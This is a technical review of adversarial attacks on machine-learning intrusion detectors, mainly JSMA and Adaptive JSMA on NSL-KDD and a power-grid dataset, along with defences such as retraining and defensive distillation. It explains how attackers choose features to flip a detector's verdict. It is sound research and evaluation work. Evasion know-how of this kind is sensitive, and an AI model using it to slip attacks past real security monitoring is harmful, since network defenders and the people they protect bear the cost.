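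It is also unclear what the attack achieved. These runs started from 1,000 benign records, so they must have made harmless traffic look malicious, but Clements and colleagues call them "integrity" attacks, which they define as making malicious traffic look harmless. In a second set of runs, which apparently started from malicious records, JSMA never succeeded.

If that reading is right, JSMA could set off false alarms at will but could not hide any attacks. This would make sense for a detector like Kitsune, because one odd value can make a normal record look abnormal, whereas a malicious record may be abnormal in many ways, and JSMA would have to correct them all. The elastic-net method succeeded every time in the second set of runs too, but had to change 8.74 features on average.

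The figures in *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* are more clearly due to JSMA. The target was a two-label neural network that caught 75.11% of the attack records in the NSL-KDD test set. JSMA changed 2.08 inputs on average and never more than four, and the detection rate fell to 24.88%. Two other attacks led to the same rate. The rates before and after add up to almost exactly 100%, so the attacks probably flipped the label of every attack record, including those the detector had missed, which it then detected. A real attacker would leave the missed records unchanged and could bring the detection rate close to zero.

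Most of these altered records could not exist. About 67% had a fractional value in a yes-or-no input, and about 67% belonged to several categories at once. For example, a connection could be partly Telnet (remote login) and partly IRC (an old chat protocol). With FGSM, every altered record had both faults.

### Adaptive JSMA

In *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues asked whether the attack still works when the altered records must obey network protocol rules. They expected the rules to make detectors harder to fool. Two of them, Papernot and McDaniel, had also worked on the original attack.

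The original JSMA either raises features or lowers them throughout a run, while Adaptive JSMA chooses a direction for each feature. It keeps the original saliency score, but rules out a feature only if raising it would push the target class's output and the combined output of the other classes in the same direction. The attack then picks the feature with the highest score and raises it if the derivative of the target class's output with respect to that feature is positive, or lowers it if the derivative is negative.

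The other difference is the protocol rules. NSL-KDD does not come with a list of rules, so Sheatsley and colleagues learned them from the data. They chose the protocol as the "primary feature", meaning the one that limits the values of the others. A rule has the form

$$x_k \Rightarrow (x_1 \in Y_1) \wedge (x_2 \in Y_2) \wedge \cdots \wedge (x_n \in Y_n).$$

If a record uses protocol $k$, every other feature must have a value that can occur with that protocol. The learning method is permissive, because it needs only one training record to conclude that a feature can occur with a protocol. By this test, 112 of the inputs can occur with TCP, 29 with ICMP and 27 with UDP.

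Suppose the attack starts from a UDP record for TFTP, a simple file-transfer service, and the saliency map favours changing the service to FTP. In the training data, FTP occurs only with TCP. The algorithm then does the following:

1. It sets the service to FTP.
2. It looks up FTP in the learned rules and finds that it needs TCP.
3. It switches the protocol from UDP to TCP.
4. It sets every input that cannot occur with TCP to zero.
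5. It searches only among TCP's inputs from then on.

The result looks like a proper TCP record, but the rules hardly restrict the attacker because TCP allows 112 of the roughly 120 inputs. Editing the word "UDP" in a record is also much easier than making the same change on a network, where the attacker would have to rebuild the attack for a different service.

The published pseudocode does not always turn off the old service's input when the attack changes the service. Step 4 clears only the inputs that the new protocol forbids. Web and IRC connections both use TCP, so when a web connection becomes an IRC connection, no line of the pseudocode turns the web input off. The researchers describe the service as "switched", so their program may have handled this elsewhere.

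### What the attack achieved

Sheatsley and colleagues trained five neural networks, each on a different fifth of the training data. The networks classified about 77% of the test records correctly, which is similar to other results on NSL-KDD. The researchers then attacked half of the test set, always aiming for the label "benign".

They published a full count for one of the networks. The half they used had 11,272 records, of which 4,856 were benign and 6,416 were attacks. The detector classified 2,532 of the attacks as benign before anyone had changed them, so only the other 3,884 had to be altered to evade it.

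The attack succeeded on 99% of those 3,884, so the share of attacks that the detector flagged fell from 61% to less than 1%. Even without JSMA, 39% of the attacks would have got past the detector. The published success rate leaves these out because it counts only the records that the researchers tried to alter.

The success rates by type of attack were 100% for DoS, 99% for probes, 100% for R2L and 3.99% for U2R. U2R was very resistant, as certain pairs of digits were, but U2R records are so rare that these failures hardly affect the average. The success against R2L is less impressive because detectors trained on this data are very poor at recognising R2L to begin with. Another network, which the researchers trained on the whole training set, recognised only 17 R2L records in the test set.

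The attack changed an average of 3.39% of the network's 123 inputs, or about 4.18 inputs. Four changed inputs can represent fewer than four changed properties of the traffic. In the TFTP example, changing the service alone affects four inputs, two for services and two for protocols.

The results were similar on UNSW-NB15, a newer data set that researchers produced with a commercial traffic generator and that includes nine types of attack. Adaptive JSMA fooled all five networks trained on it in essentially every attempt.

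Sheatsley and colleagues also tried the successful examples on models that the attack had not seen. The table shows the lowest and highest share that fooled each kind of model:

| Model tested | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on a different fifth of the data | 51–93% | 50–97% |
| Logistic regression | 24–49% | 53–72% |
| Support vector machine | 34–55% | 48–81% |
| Decision tree | 25–41% | 8–29% |
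| Nearest neighbours | 17–44% | 25–53% |

The examples transferred fairly well to similar networks and less well to other kinds of model. One probable reason is that the attack stops as soon as its own model misclassifies the record, which leaves the record only just across the decision boundary. On traffic signs, the same attack hardly transferred (at most 3%). The researchers attribute this to the much larger number of inputs, which gives models more ways to separate the classes.

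These conditions favour the attacker because all the models use the same features and their training data comes from the same collection. An outsider attacking a company's detector would have neither advantage.

A cruder version of the attack worked even better. The researchers counted which changes Adaptive JSMA made most often, then applied the top six to every NSL-KDD record without computing any new derivatives. This fooled all five neural networks 100% of the time, but failed against decision trees in at least half of the cases. If the same six changes work on every record, the networks must rely heavily on a few features.

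### Does a flow relabelled as IRC still do its attack?

In nearly all the altered NSL-KDD records, the attack set the service to IRC and increased num_access_files, a feature that concerns access to files during the connection. Records in the data set with IRC or with high values of this feature are overwhelmingly benign. The detector had learned these accidental correlations, and JSMA exploited them.

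Whether the attack would still work depends on its type. A flood aimed at a web server would fail, because changing the service to IRC sends the traffic somewhere else. Password guessing against an FTP server would fail for the same reason. A scan could include the IRC port, but scanning that port alone would discover very little. The change is easiest when an infected machine is talking to the attacker's own server, because the attacker can then pick any port.

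The file feature, num_access_files, is a worse problem. In a flood of half-open TCP connections, no connection gets far enough for anyone to access a file. But IRC and num_access_files can both occur with TCP, so the learned rules would accept a record of a half-open connection that is also an IRC chat session that accessed several files, even though no such connection could exist.

Sheatsley and colleagues agree that a disguised attack has to remain an attack, so a disguised DoS attack must still deny service. They did not test this because whether a flood succeeds depends on the network it hits, and NSL-KDD is so old that a network rebuilt with modern hardware would behave differently. They add that for scans, it is hard to say whether the information would have been useful to the attacker.

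Some features presumably have to stay fixed for the attack to work, but nobody is certain which. So they froze random sets of features and checked whether Adaptive JSMA could still succeed by changing the rest. They crafted more than 17 million examples from the 317 attack records that a new detector classified with the most confidence. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 features. With five random features, it was still slightly below 50%.

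This is good evidence that the weakness does not come from only one or two bad features, but weaker evidence that real attacks can get through. The features an attacker controls are not a random selection, and they might all be useless for evasion, as in the four-feature alarm, where losing one feature could make evasion impossible. An average of 50% over many random sets is compatible with complete failure on the set the attacker controls. Also, if one of the five features is the service, the attacker can choose among dozens of values for it.

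*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) lists four requirements for an attack on real objects, citing earlier work by Pierazzi and colleagues. The attacker must be able to make the changes, the object must keep its function, the changes must survive preprocessing, and the result must be plausible. Protocol rules cover only part of the last requirement.

In a review of attacks published since 2022, elShehaby and Matrawy found that researchers seldom evaluate whether their altered traffic still does harm. Packets with wrong header values never get past the destination's first checks, and editing the contents of a database injection attack will most likely stop it from working.

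### Two papers that seem to disagree

Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that network rules do not appear to make detectors more robust, but the same group had apparently found the opposite a year earlier. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 82% of crafted examples broke the rules of their domain, and that enforcing the rules restored up to 34% of a model's accuracy.

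The later paper does not retract the earlier one. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) had already presented Adaptive JSMA and concluded that rules do not help. The two lines of work ran in parallel and tested different things.

The 2021 rules are much stricter. To learn them, the researchers started with every possible rule of a certain form and deleted each one that any record contradicted. Suppose the data contains SSH over TCP, NTP over UDP, and DNS over both. Two of the surviving rules are "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP" and "the protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS". Together they exclude SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP.

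On NSL-KDD, the method yielded 5,330 rules about which values can occur together. It needs so much computation that the researchers first had to cut the 41 features to 11, which lowered the detector's accuracy from 77% to 70%. They also kept every feature within the range seen in the data for that type of attack. For example, if denial-of-service records always have high packet rates, the attacker can't disguise one by giving it a low rate. This limit is a rough substitute for checking that the attack still works, and Adaptive JSMA has no comparable limit.

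The two papers also use different attacks. The 82% comes from PGD, which changes nearly every feature a little and so has many chances to break a rule. The researchers also built an attack that combines PGD's small steps with JSMA's saliency map. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and a program could repair almost all of them by adjusting a few features. The two papers therefore largely agree on attacks like JSMA.

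(The 67% of impossible records in *A Deeper Analysis* does not contradict this. In those experiments, JSMA moved yes-or-no inputs in steps of 0.1. Sheatsley and colleagues moved them in whole steps, which avoids fractional values altogether.)

The 34% comes from a second data set, of phishing websites, not from network data. It also depends on how the researchers counted examples that the program could not repair. They recorded these as correctly classified, which is reasonable because a defender could discard impossible inputs. But the recovered accuracy then includes both examples that the model classified correctly after repair and examples that it never had to classify.

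| | Adaptive JSMA | The 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | which features can occur with which protocol | which values can occur together, and the range for each type of attack |
| Features in NSL-KDD | 41 | 11 |
| Attack behind the main figures | JSMA, obeying the rules at every step | PGD, with repairs afterwards |
| Attacker's goal | the label "benign" | any wrong label |
| Measure | share of attempts that succeed | accuracy, counting unrepairable examples as correct |

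In the 2021 experiments, the detector's accuracy falls when it mistakes a DoS attack for a probe. It would still raise an alarm, however, so the mistake would not help an attacker who wants to avoid detection.

Strict rules therefore seem to stop many careless attacks, while an attack that changes only a few features and respects weak rules gets through easily. Nobody has run Adaptive JSMA's exact test under the 2021 rules. Using the rules as a filter would also reject some unaltered records. When the researchers learned the rules from the NSL-KDD training set alone, 1.7% of the unaltered test records broke them. At that rate, Axelsson's hypothetical installation, with its million records a day, would reject 17,000 records daily.

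### What attackers do in practice

All of this assumes an attacker who computes derivatives. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for such attackers and could not identify any. They argue that actual attackers beat learned systems with simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given defences against academic attacks a low priority. Their paper covers machine learning in security generally and does not focus on intrusion detection.

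*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the point to network detectors but relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for it, so it is not independent confirmation. The absence of known cases is also weak evidence by itself, because an attack that evades a detector leaves no alarm to investigate. A stronger reason for scepticism is that outsiders can rarely see a detector's verdicts, let alone its derivatives.

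elShehaby and Matrawy see three routes that might still work: changing the traffic blindly or at random, getting feedback through some side channel, or obtaining recent training data and building a substitute from it. Only the last of these resembles the experiments on NSL-KDD. It gets harder if the defender keeps retraining the detector on new traffic, because the derivatives keep changing. In their own experiments, regular retraining reduced the effect of gradient-based attacks even though the training data contained no adversarial examples.

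Blind changes need no knowledge of the model, so *A No-Defense Defense* treats them as the most practical option. They give inconsistent results, as elShehaby and Matrawy point out, but an attacker with many machines and plenty of time may not mind.

### Tests with real packets

The next step is to alter the packets themselves and run the detector on the result. Even saving the traffic to disk can weaken an attack. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) studied an FGSM-based attack that disturbs the timing between packets. Its changes lost some of their effect after the researchers wrote the altered traffic to a capture file and read it back, which a feature-space experiment would not have revealed. They tested only one family of attacks, and a more robust one might survive.

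*PLAA* (2026) works from the original packet captures of three collections, including NSL-KDD. The attack changes packets to shift the features of the whole flow, and the researchers assess both whether the traffic evades the detector and whether it keeps its harmful behaviour. They concentrate on slow DoS, password guessing and scans, where avoiding an alarm helps the attacker, and leave out fast DoS because a flood can succeed without evading detection. That reasoning also counts against the Adaptive JSMA results, where DoS was one of the two classes with 100% success.

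*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an earlier experiment that provides the strongest evidence that evasion works on live traffic. An attacker on a live connection can only alter packets as they go out, without knowing what the finished flow will look like. The researchers therefore had one program predict the flow's features and another choose among a fixed set of permitted changes. This evaded most of the classifiers they tested at least 64.2% of the time. The method draws little on JSMA, but the result shows that an attacker can fool a learned detector without editing the feature vector.

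The detector in *IDSMorph* (2026) held up much better. *IDSMorph* tests it against an attacker that has full knowledge of normal traffic patterns and imitates them. The detector's performance fell by less than 2 points when the attacker imitated packets, and by less than 3 when it also imitated users' interactions with services. The detector looks at which services a machine contacts and in what order, so traffic can still stand out even if each packet looks normal. Its developers ran these tests themselves, using particular imitation strategies, and they acknowledge that an attacker who copied every observed service access could remove the evidence the detector relies on.

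## Retraining a power-grid detector on crafted examples

The experiments on NSL-KDD used JSMA only as an attack. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems* (2020), Anthi, Williams and colleagues also used it to generate training data for detectors that monitor a power grid. They report that crafted examples lowered the scores of two detectors by 16 and 20 percentage points, and that the scores rose again after they added some of these examples to the training data. In a revised version, published in a journal under the same title in 2021, they report smaller falls of 6 and 11 points.

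Both versions include confusion matrices, which show that the detectors could barely tell attacks from normal operation even before anyone altered the data. It is therefore hard to say what the retraining achieved.

### A miniature grid

The data come from a scaled-down power system that Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory built. It has two generators and four relays. Each relay controls a breaker, a switch that cuts the current. The relays open their breakers whenever they detect a fault and cannot check whether the fault is real.

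Each row of data has 128 features. Four measuring units supply 29 each, including the size and angle of voltages and currents. The other 12 come from relay logs, the control panel and Snort, an ordinary network intrusion detector.

Attacks on this grid can look much like everyday events. An attacker inside the network can order a relay to open its breaker, as operators do for maintenance. Another attack falsifies readings to imitate a short circuit, and a third changes a relay's settings so that it ignores real faults.

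Anthi and colleagues also list short circuits and line maintenance as attacks, and *Development of an Edge Resilient ML Ensemble to Tolerate ICS Adversarial Attacks* (2024) repeats their list. *CRUPL* (2025), which uses the same data, treats both as normal events. So does *Real-Time Power System Event Detection* (2022), which counts 28 attacks among the 37 simulated events. The mistake is probably only in the description of the data, because 55,663 of the 78,377 rows (71%) are malicious, which is close to 28 out of 37 (76%). If short circuits and maintenance counted as attacks, nearly every row would be malicious.

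### Crafting on one model, testing on another

Anthi and colleagues randomly split the rows into a training set (60%) and a test set (40%). They chose the two models that did best in cross-validation, where a model trains on part of the data and predicts the rest. One was J48, a decision tree, which compares one feature after another with fixed thresholds. The other was a random forest, in which many decision trees vote.

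Neither tree model has derivatives for JSMA to use, so the researchers trained a neural network, ran JSMA against it on every attack row in the test set, and gave the altered rows to both models. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses the same workaround with a different attack.

In this grey-box attack, the attacker knows the data and the features but not the detector's model. The hypothetical attacker in the journal article is the plant's chief network engineer, who would plausibly have this access but could probably do damage without a Jacobian-based attack.

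### What θ and γ mean

The attack has two settings, θ and γ. Anthi and colleagues describe θ as the percentage of features to change and γ as the amount of change. But they based their code on CleverHans, a public software library whose source code defines θ as the amount added to each chosen feature and γ as the largest share of features that the attack may change. The journal article uses the first convention to describe the algorithm and the second to explain an example. The results presumably use the library's definitions.

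Like the original attack, CleverHans changes features in pairs. It can change at most 12 of the 128 features when γ = 0.1, 50 when γ = 0.4 and 114 when γ = 0.9. The setting θ = 0.2, γ = 0.4 therefore adds 0.2 to each of up to 50 features. Someone following the written description would instead change about 25 features by 0.4 each.

Unlike the original attack, the library's version changes each feature at most once, even if θ is small. It stops as soon as the neural network gives the target label, so γ only limits how many features it can change. A row that fools the network after 20 changes comes out the same with γ = 0.4 as with γ = 0.9.

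The example in the preprint doesn't quite fit either convention. With both settings at 0.1, a voltage angle goes from 0.764515 to 0.765000, and three other readings change by less. Rounding to three significant figures would explain all four changes, so JSMA probably didn't change these readings. With both settings at 0.9, one reading goes from 0.361 to 0.538, although adding 0.9 should have taken it to the limit of 1. Perhaps the researchers rescaled the data after the attack. If they rounded the crafted rows but not the originals, the rounding alone could have moved some readings across a tree's thresholds.

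### How much the settings mattered

In the preprint, J48 flagged 45% of the 22,362 crafted attack rows (10,037) at θ = 0.1, γ = 0.3, and 82% (18,259) at θ = 0.3, γ = 0.2. The random forest flagged 56% at θ = 0.2, γ = 0.4, and 95% at θ = 0.5, γ = 0.9.

Judging these figures requires knowing how many attacks the detectors caught before the alteration, but the preprint's matrix for "the original test set" probably describes the wrong data. It adds up to 47,026 rows, the size of the training set, while the test set has 31,351. It also gives an F1 of 0.88, close to the 0.87 that J48 reached in cross-validation and far from the 0.66 reported in the text for J48 on the test set.

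The missing detection rates can be estimated from the other numbers. JSMA altered only attack rows, so each detector's results on harmless rows are the same with and without the attack. The preprint also gives each detector's weighted F1 on the original test set, which averages the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless rows, weighted by the number of rows in each class. Together, these imply that the random forest caught about 84% of the unaltered attacks and J48 about 76%.

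At the worst settings for the defender, detection fell by roughly 27 points for the random forest and 31 for J48. At the other two settings, both detectors caught more attacks than before. Most of the settings raised the random forest's F1.

(The matrices also settle a small inconsistency. According to the text, the random forest's F1 fell by 16 points, from 0.67 to 0.57, which would be only 10. Its matrix gives 0.51, so the 16 is right and "0.57" looks like a slip.)

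JSMA changes rows to cross the neural network's decision boundary, and a change that moves a row towards "harmless" in the network may push it across one of a tree's thresholds in the wrong direction. Another possible reason is the default in CleverHans, which picks a class the network did not predict if the user doesn't name a target. Any attack row that the network had already misclassified as harmless would then move towards "malicious". Anthi and colleagues do not mention whether they set a target.

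They conclude that an attacker has to tune the attack's settings carefully. But tuning requires the detector's classifications, which the attacker in their study doesn't have, and badly guessed settings make the attack easier to detect.

### Alarms during normal operation

The detectors' errors on unaltered rows are a bigger problem. Of the 8,989 harmless rows in the preprint's test set, J48 flagged 5,327 (59%) and the random forest flagged 6,149 (68%). The random forest classified roughly 69% of all test rows correctly, less than the 71% or so that a detector would get by flagging everything.

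The journal article changed the mix of rows. It balanced the training set, with 13,725 rows of each kind, and cut the attack rows in the test set to about 3,600. The false alarm rates fell, but so did the detection rates:

| Share of rows flagged | Random forest, preprint | J48, preprint | Random forest, journal | J48, journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless rows | 68% | 59% | 38% | 42% |
| Unaltered attacks | about 84% | about 76% | 54% | 56% |
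| Crafted attacks, more damaging setting shown | 56% | 45% | 34% | 27% |
| Crafted attacks, less damaging setting shown | 95% | 82% | 61% | 68% |

(The journal's matrices for crafted rows have the two detectors' results on harmless rows the wrong way round. The table uses the ones from the unaltered test, which fit most of the stated F1 scores.)

In every column, the more damaging setting made the crafted attacks less likely to set off an alarm than rows from normal operation. The attack succeeded, but against detectors whose alarm rate was originally only 14 to 17 points higher for attacks than for normal operation.

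Neither version explains why the detectors performed so poorly. The random forest had an F1 of 0.93 in cross-validation, but on test rows drawn at random from the same data, it had 0.67 in the preprint and 0.61 in the journal. Random splits usually make a detector look better than it is because, as Zaro (2026) warns in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, they put nearly identical records from one attack session in both the training and test sets. The researchers may have scaled the two sets differently, which could produce such a gap, but that is a guess.

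### Do such examples usually fool trees?

Experiments on handwritten digits give some support to the idea that examples crafted on a neural network should also fool a decision tree. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, compared six kinds of model and found decision trees the most vulnerable. The trees misclassified between 47% and 89% of the examples, depending on the model used for crafting. However, most of those examples came from FGSM rather than JSMA.

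Results on network traffic are less favourable to the attacker. Adaptive JSMA's examples fooled decision trees less than half the time. In *Comprehensive Botnet Detection by Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (2024), a decision tree mostly resisted examples that fooled a neural network, with exceptions for a few features.

Zaro found almost no transfer to tree-based models. A random forest and XGBoost, another model built from many trees, still detected about 99.9% of attacks when tested on FGSM and PGD examples from a neural network, even with the largest changes. The same PGD examples cut a small convolutional network's detection rate to 76%. Zaro then searched exhaustively for changes that would fool the trees directly, and showed that at least 98.8% of the attacks could not be altered within the allowed limits to evade the random forest. The trees were therefore robust to direct attacks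 as well as transferred ones, at least when the attacker could change only 42 of the 82 features. Zaro suspects that the trees rely on the other features but didn't verify this.

Anthi and colleagues report no such restriction, which may be why their trees were easier to fool. Or the trees' confidence on the test rows may have been so low that almost any change would have altered many classifications. Changing the same number of features by the same amount at random would test this. Zaro included this control and found that random changes hardly affected the detectors. The power-grid study had no such control, so its results can't show that the derivatives mattered.

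### What the retraining achieved

To defend each detector, Anthi and colleagues took the crafted rows from the setting that had hurt it most, added a random 20% of them (about 4,470 rows) to the training set, and retrained it. This is adversarial retraining, though they call it adversarial training.

After retraining, the reported weighted F1 on crafted rows was 0.76 for the random forest and 0.80 for J48, gains of 2 and 11 points. These gains seem to be measured against each detector's best score on crafted rows before retraining, so the gains at the most damaging settings were probably larger. The random forest improved at every setting, while J48 improved significantly at only about 30% of them.

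Both detectors could have reached these scores after retraining without any drop in their false alarm rates. If the random forest caught every crafted attack and still flagged 68% of harmless rows, its weighted F1 would be 0.76. If J48 caught every attack and kept its false alarm rate of 59%, it would score 0.80. Other combinations could give the same scores, and neither version reports false alarms after retraining. But the retrained detectors may well have learned to recognise crafted rows while still raising false alarms as often as before.

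The test rows weren't very new, either. Every setting of JSMA started from the same 22,362 attack rows, so an attack in the retraining sample could reappear in the test, crafted with a different setting. If both settings used the same θ, the two versions could be identical, because γ only limits how many features JSMA can change.

Retraining was also the first time the detectors trained on rows from the test set, on which they had done much worse than in cross-validation. Training on unaltered attack rows from that set might have helped just as much. Anthi and colleagues didn't try this, so the gain can't be credited to the adversarial changes.

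The journal article improves the design by averaging over ten random samples of 10% and leaving the setting used for retraining out of the test, although the other settings still start from the same attacks. Yet it reports the same two scores as the preprint, 0.76 and 0.80, even though the training and test sets are different. If the false alarm rates were unchanged, catching every attack in the new test set would give scores of only 0.74 and 0.71. Either false alarms also became rarer or the preprint's figures were left in by mistake.

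Even if the gains are real, they come from the mildest of the four tests, which uses further examples of the same attack. Anthi and colleagues also kept using examples crafted on the old neural network, whereas Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA again on their retrained digit network. An attacker who knew about the retraining could train a substitute on the enlarged data and craft new examples on it.

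Anthi and colleagues leave other crafting methods to future work, and they did not check whether a grid could produce the altered readings. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) points out that electrical readings depend on one another, and that changing a few of them a lot can exceed normal physical limits. In *Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis* (2019), JSMA's changes to voltage signals were obvious enough for operators or a routine check for bad data to catch, while FGSM's were not. Anthi and colleagues also did not test on recorded attacks from outside their own data set, whereas the water-plant study, *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025), did.

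Zaro's main experiment suggests that a detector's resistance to crafted examples may be a poor predictor of how well it catches new attacks. Zaro trained four detectors with one family of attacks left out, such as port scans or password guessing, then tested them on that family with the false alarm rate set to about 1%. The random forest caught 99.7% of known attacks under the strongest realistic changes, but on average only 76% of attacks from a family it had never seen. XGBoost was just as robust to the changes but caught only 40% of attacks from unseen families. None of these detectors had trained on crafted examples, so the experiment doesn't test retraining itself.

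## Defences tested on crafting methods they were not trained on

The power-grid study tested its retrained detectors on more JSMA examples, but an attacker can use another algorithm. In 2016, image researchers found that a defence that had stopped nearly every JSMA attempt offered almost no protection against a different algorithm.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence against the attack that several of them had just published. It modifies the softmax, the final step that turns a network's logits $z$ into probabilities, by dividing every logit by a number $T$ called the temperature:

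$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

A high temperature makes a network's output probabilities more even. The defender trains one network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. A second network of the same design is then trained to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, which the defender resets to 1 when the network is in use. Papernot and colleagues expected the second network's output to change less when its input changed, which would leave only small gradients for JSMA to use in choosing which pixels to alter.

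Distillation appeared to work very well against JSMA in their tests. For each of 100 handwritten digits, they used JSMA to try to make the network output each of the nine wrong digits. This succeeded in 95.89% of attempts against an ordinary network and 0.45% against one distilled at $T = 100$. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Distillation changed accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1.4 percentage points.

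*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains what had happened. Training divided the logits by 100, so the network learned to make them roughly 100 times larger. When the temperature is set back to 1, the softmax receives these larger logits undivided. If the gap between two logits would normally be 5, it is now about 500, and the losing class gets a probability of around $10^{-217}$. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, and so do the derivatives. Papernot's group had attacked the distilled networks with the version of JSMA that uses probabilities, so the attack had no nonzero derivatives to rank.

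(The version that uses logits fails for another reason. Distillation magnifies the weakness that Weighted JSMA later corrected, which is that hopeless classes count as much as the leading one.)

Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack mainly by dividing the logits by $T$ again before computing the derivatives. They also replaced the product in the saliency score with a difference, and searched single pixels instead of pairs without losing accuracy. Against a distilled network, the repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels. The comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

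A month later, Carlini and Wagner published an attack that needed no special repair. It looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z$ stands for the logits and $t$ for the target class. With $\kappa = 0$, the term $f$ is positive until the target's logit catches up with the highest of the others, then stays at zero. The constant $c$ sets how much the attack cares about fooling the network compared with keeping the change small, and the attack searches for the smallest $c$ that works.

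This form suits the L2 distance. A second version of the attack keeps the number of changed pixels small. It starts by allowing changes to every pixel, runs the L2 version, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until it can no longer fool the network. JSMA instead starts with no changed pixels and adds more. A third version keeps the largest change to any single pixel small.

All three versions of the attack fooled distilled networks on every image tested. On digits, the average number of changed pixels was 19, compared with 16 for an ordinary network. Raising $\kappa$ makes the network more confident in its wrong answer. High-confidence examples crafted on an ordinary network also fooled a distilled one, so an attacker didn't need the distilled network's derivatives.

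The defence failed because it only kept JSMA from finding adversarial examples that still existed, which researchers call gradient masking. The attacker didn't need a new kind of change, since JSMA and its repaired version both try to change few pixels. Carlini and Wagner advise anyone who proposes a defence to find out why existing attacks fail on it, and whether a small modification would make them work again. This is the core of the adaptive evaluation that NIST asks for.

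Image researchers now usually start with AutoAttack, which *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes as a combination of four complementary attacks with no settings to tune. Using AutoAttack makes a weak test less likely, but a fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness specific to one defence.

### One large change or a hundred small ones

Adversarial training only prepares a detector for the changes that the training attack is allowed to make, however strong that attack is. Training a detector that reads 100 features against small changes to all of them does not guarantee that it will withstand a large change to one, or vice versa.

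Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, use a simple statistical model to prove that it is sometimes impossible for a detector to resist both kinds of attack.

Suppose one of the 100 features is strong, with a value of +1 for 95% of attacks and −1 for the other 5%, and the reverse for harmless flows. The other 99 are weak. Each averages +0.2 for attacks and −0.2 for harmless flows, with random noise of standard deviation 1, so one alone barely distinguishes attacks from harmless flows. Their sum distinguishes them much better, because it averages +19.8 for attacks and −19.8 for harmless flows, with a standard deviation of about 10.

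One detector reads only the strong feature, and another reads only the sum of the weak ones. This is how often each is right:

| Detector | Unaltered flows | Every feature moved by 0.4 | One feature moved by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 96.3% |

Moving every feature by 0.4 leaves the strong feature clearly positive, at 0.6 instead of 1, but shifts the sum by 39.6 and reverses its sign. Moving only the strong feature by 2 changes it from 1 to −1 and barely affects the sum.

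An attack whose weak features have all moved down by 0.4 has the same statistics as a harmless flow whose strong feature has flipped, so any classifier must give both the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for every possible classifier, the error rate averaged over the two kinds of change is at least 50%.

The theorem is less damaging for an intrusion detector than it looks, because the proof lets the attacker alter harmless flows as well, whereas someone trying to avoid an alarm disguises only attacks. The defender can therefore sound the alarm if *either* the strong feature or the sum indicates an attack. In the example, this catches about 95% of attacks after the many small changes and 98% after the one large change. However, it also produces a false alarm rate of about 7%, which would be far too high on most networks, and if the attacker makes both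 changes at once, the detection rate falls to about 2%.

### Training against several kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh found a similar trade-off in real image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against L-infinity changes classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could use either an L-infinity change or an L1 change, where the limit is on the sum of all the changes, so a few can be large. Training on whichever of the two attacks did more damage to each image raised accuracy to 61.1%, still below the 66.2% a single network could have reached if there were no trade-off.

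Results were worse on handwritten digits, where networks trained against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together got only about half the digits right when the attacker could choose among the three. Part of the reason was gradient masking again. The networks had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold, which is a sensible defence against small changes. A larger change gets over the threshold, but the derivative just below it is zero, so an attack that follows derivatives gets no signal to increase the change. Attacks that don't use derivatives broke the networks easily. JSMA also follows derivatives, so it would presumably have been less effective, and a tester who relied on it would have overestimated the defence.

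Combining changes can also beat a defence that resists each of them alone. A digit classifier trained against L-infinity changes and small rotations was right 83.8% of the time when the attacker chose one of the two, but 62.6% when the attacker could blend them.

A network's robustness score depends on how researchers combine results from different attacks. Tramèr and Boneh count an image as safe only if no allowed attack works on it, which fits an attacker who can try several. *Generalist++* (2025) reports "union robustness" as the average of the accuracies under L-infinity and L2 attacks. The CIFAR-10 network trained only against L-infinity changes would score 44.9% on a similar average, instead of 16.4%.

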